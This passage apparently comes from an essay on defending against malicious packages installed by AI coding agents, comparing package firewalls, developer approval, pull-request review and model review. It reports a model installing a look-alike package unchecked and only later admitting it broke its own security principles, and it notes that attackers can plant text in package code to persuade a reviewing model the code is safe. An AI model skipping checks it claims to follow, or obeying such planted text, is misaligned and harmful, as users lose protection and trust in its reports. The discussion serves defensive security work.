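|---|---|---|
| Look at the registry page | 1 minute | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Read the lines that a scanner has marked | 2.2 minutes | Nearly 3 hours |
| Read all the code | 2.5 hours | 200 hours |

The one-minute figure is a guess. The 2.2-minute figure is the pace of the experts who checked the test set for Guo and colleagues. The last row assumes 1,000 lines per package and a reading speed of 400 lines an hour, which comes to five working weeks for one install.

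All three estimates are rough. The average of 79 is several years old, and npm packages range from a few lines to many thousands. Projects also share many packages, so a company that records its reviews would need less time for the next install. But if each of the 80 packages had four new releases a year, somebody would have to review 320 updates a year for one direct dependency, which is more than one every working day.

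A company can realistically do the shortest of these reviews for a few packages, but not the longest for an ordinary project. Only the longest comes close to what people imagine when they hear that someone has reviewed a dependency.

### Review by a model

Companies increasingly use models to review code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews overtook human ones within months. Most developers still use models to assist their own reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their own review, while at most 23% let it write review comments on its own. A model that reads only the pull request, like a person who does so, gets the new package's name but not its code.

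A model can also review the installed files. In one test by Bagmar and Saraf, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a malicious package ten times out of ten after installing it. It found the code that sent data out on import, identified the untrusted server and recommended removal. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to install the package in all ten of its runs.

Sonnet could therefore recognise the attack but did not look for it while setting up the project. In one session, Opus likewise installed `tdqm`, the look-alike of tqdm, without checking it. When the user asked whether it had verified the package, Opus listed the checks it should have made and admitted, "I violated my own security principles." The package turned out to be harmless.

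Ten detections in ten runs is limited evidence, since the true detection rate could still be as low as about 72%. All ten reviews were of the same package, whose code openly collected information and sent it away. The question included the words "Anything look off?", which invites suspicion, and the test did not measure how often the model wrongly flags harmless packages.

The review also came after the package's code had run. A harness could do the review before installation by downloading the archive, having a model read it and installing the package only if the model found nothing. But at the pace of SocketAI, the model-based detector in the npm comparison, reviewing 80 packages one after another would take more than three hours. A company could shorten the wait by running the reviews in parallel, and a seller could review each release once for all its customers.

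An attacker can add text to a package's code to persuade the model reviewing it that the code is safe. The model should therefore have no tools or credentials, and its approval should never override a malware list or a cooldown.

Socket advertises a much larger result in a banner on its website: "Anthropic automated 95% of dependency reviews with Socket". This is a seller's claim about its own product, and the banner does not define a review or give the number of mistakes. If most reviews concern routine updates of familiar packages, a tool could handle 95% of them by approving every package that has no alert, which would save a lot of work. Making the right decision about 95% of the malicious or doubtful packages would be far more impressive.

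The claim is good evidence that a customer with many dependencies considers it practical to let software clear the ordinary cases, but it is not evidence that the software catches more malware than people did. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how many reviews there were, how many malicious packages they included and what happened to the remaining 5%.

### What people judge better

Malware is only one of the things a reviewer considers, and tools are weaker on most of the others.

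Human reviewers can question packages that are legitimate but unnecessary. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark for decisions about whether a project needs a package, and give the example of a project whose date-parsing tests fail. The project already includes dateutil, a library that can parse these dates, so the right repair is to use it. An agent could also make the tests pass by adding another parsing library. A firewall would allow the extra library because it is legitimate, but a reviewer who knows the project would ask why it needs two.

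A licence can be fine in one product and unacceptable in another. The GNU General Public License, for example, generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to offer the program's source under the same licence. That may not matter for an internal tool, but it can matter a great deal for software a company sells. An automated check can read a licence's name and enforce a list of permitted licences, but a person has to write the list and handle the exceptions.

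When a package has had no release for years, a person can read the project's discussions, check whether anyone still answers security reports, and decide whether the company could maintain the code itself.

People also know which sources they have reason to trust. An employee may see at once that a package server named in a project's files does not belong to the company. That knowledge is most useful if an administrator puts the company's servers on an approved list, so the decision doesn't depend on who is watching the agent.

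People supply many of the verdicts that blocking tools use. Eriksen found the malicious codexui-android release, and users reported the LiteLLM compromise to PyPI. One expert's careful reading can protect everyone whose tool receives the verdict, which is a better use of rare skill than asking each team to read the same 80 packages to protect its own project.

### The controls side by side

The table compares four controls. The package firewall is one that combines a malware list with a cooldown.

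| | Package firewall | Developer approves the command | Colleague reviews the pull request | Model reviews the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the files arrive | Before the install | After the agent has run the code | Before or after the install, depending on the setup |
| Speed | Usually a quick lookup | Seconds for a click, minutes for a real check | Minutes of reading, after a wait | Seconds to minutes per package |
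| Cost | Free or a subscription, plus time spent on false blocks | An interruption for each request | Skilled staff time | Model usage, plus time spent on false alarms |
| What it can recognise | Versions on the list and releases that are too new, including transitive ones | Wrong names and packages unrelated to the task | Needless packages, unsuitable licences, poor maintenance, odd sources | Suspicious code and sources, sometimes before anyone has reported them |
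| Consistency | Same result for everyone until the list or rules change | Depends on attention and on the number of prompts | Depends on the reviewer and workload | Depends on the model, the prompt and the harness |
| Accountability | Administrator for the rules, seller for the verdicts | The developer, if the harness keeps a record | A named reviewer | Whoever decided to rely on the model |

A name on an approval shows whom to ask about a change, but doesn't prove that the person understood it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers admitted that they sometimes accept an agent's code without fully understanding it, because writing it again would cost too much time. Almost as many (46%) were uneasy about being held responsible for code of this kind. Only 20% kept logs of agents' actions or audited them, so many teams might struggle to find out who approved a malicious install,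 or whether anyone did.

A firewall usually keeps a more complete record than a human reviewer, because it can log each decision with the package version and the reason. But if the record contains only the word "malicious", the company can't question the firewall seller's judgement in much detail. If the verdict is wrong, an administrator still has to decide what to do.

### Block first, then review new direct dependencies

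The controls work at different times and recognise different things, so a company can combine them. One sensible arrangement is to let the firewall check every package and ask people to review only new direct dependencies, the packages that the agent itself added to the manifest. It works like this:

1. The firewall refuses known malware and releases that are too new, for direct and transitive dependencies alike. Nobody at the keyboard can override it.
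2. Packages that pass go into a sandbox without valuable credentials, where the agent continues its work.
3. The pull request lists each new direct dependency, with the agent's reason for adding it, its licence and the number of packages it brings along.
4. A reviewer decides whether the project should keep it.

The main argument for blocking before human review is that malware has to be stopped at install, while questions of need, licence and maintenance can wait for a reviewer. Blocking first also lets reviewers concentrate on direct dependencies. A reviewer can spend ten minutes on one direct dependency, but spending ten minutes on each of the 80 packages it brings in would take more than 13 hours. Developers no longer have to answer a prompt for every install, so they are more likely to read the prompts that remain.

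The strongest objection to human review is that attackers often hide malware where reviewers wouldn't look. A reviewer of direct dependencies would have missed the PromptMink malware, which was in a transitive one. In the axios and LiteLLM attacks, the malware was in, or brought in by, an update to a package that projects had long used, so there was no new direct dependency to review. Only the firewall could have blocked it, and until a verdict arrived, the firewall would have had only its cooldown to rely on.

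A company can narrow this gap by also requiring a review when an update adds a package that the project has never used. The malicious axios release added such a package, but so did a harmless FastAPI release, so the rule should prompt a review rather than block the update automatically. How often it would interrupt people is unknown.

The second objection is that even new direct dependencies may be too numerous for people to review. In the projects that Singla and colleagues examined, 45% of agents' dependency changes were additions, or about seven additions for every ten pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, active developers opened an average of 44 pull requests each in April 2026. If both figures applied to the same team, each developer would produce about 31 additions a month, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than five hours.

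The estimate of how many added packages need review is probably too high. A pull request that starts a new project adds its whole manifest at once, and the same package can be counted several times if a project has several manifests. Exempting packages the company has already accepted would remove many of the rest. But a team should count its own additions before promising to review them all, or reviewers will start approving packages by habit too.

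A firewall may also make reviewers less careful. They may assume a package is safe because a tool has checked it, although the check shows only that no rule forbids it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. They did not study firewalls, so it is unclear whether a firewall has this effect. Writing "no malware report found" instead of "safe" in the pull request would help.

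Some malware would pass both blocking and human review. If codexui-android had stolen its first token a week before anyone noticed, a firewall with a three-day cooldown would have allowed it, and so would a reviewer who checked its popularity and its GitHub code. The sandbox and short-lived credentials would then have to limit the loss, but they could do so only as far as the tool could work without the real login.

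Companies with a great deal to lose may prefer to review packages before they are installed, by restricting agents to a private registry of packages that staff have examined. This is the safest of these arrangements for a system with few dependencies that seldom change, such as software that controls machinery. In an ordinary web project, agents would spend much of their time waiting for reviews, and developers would have a strong incentive to bypass the registry.

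For most teams, blocking first is the better default. It causes little disruption if mistaken blocks are easy to correct, and it protects the project when reviewers are not looking. Teams should keep human review but narrow it to deciding whether the project ought to depend on a package and its maintainers. Reviewers should not have to certify that 80 packages contain no malware.
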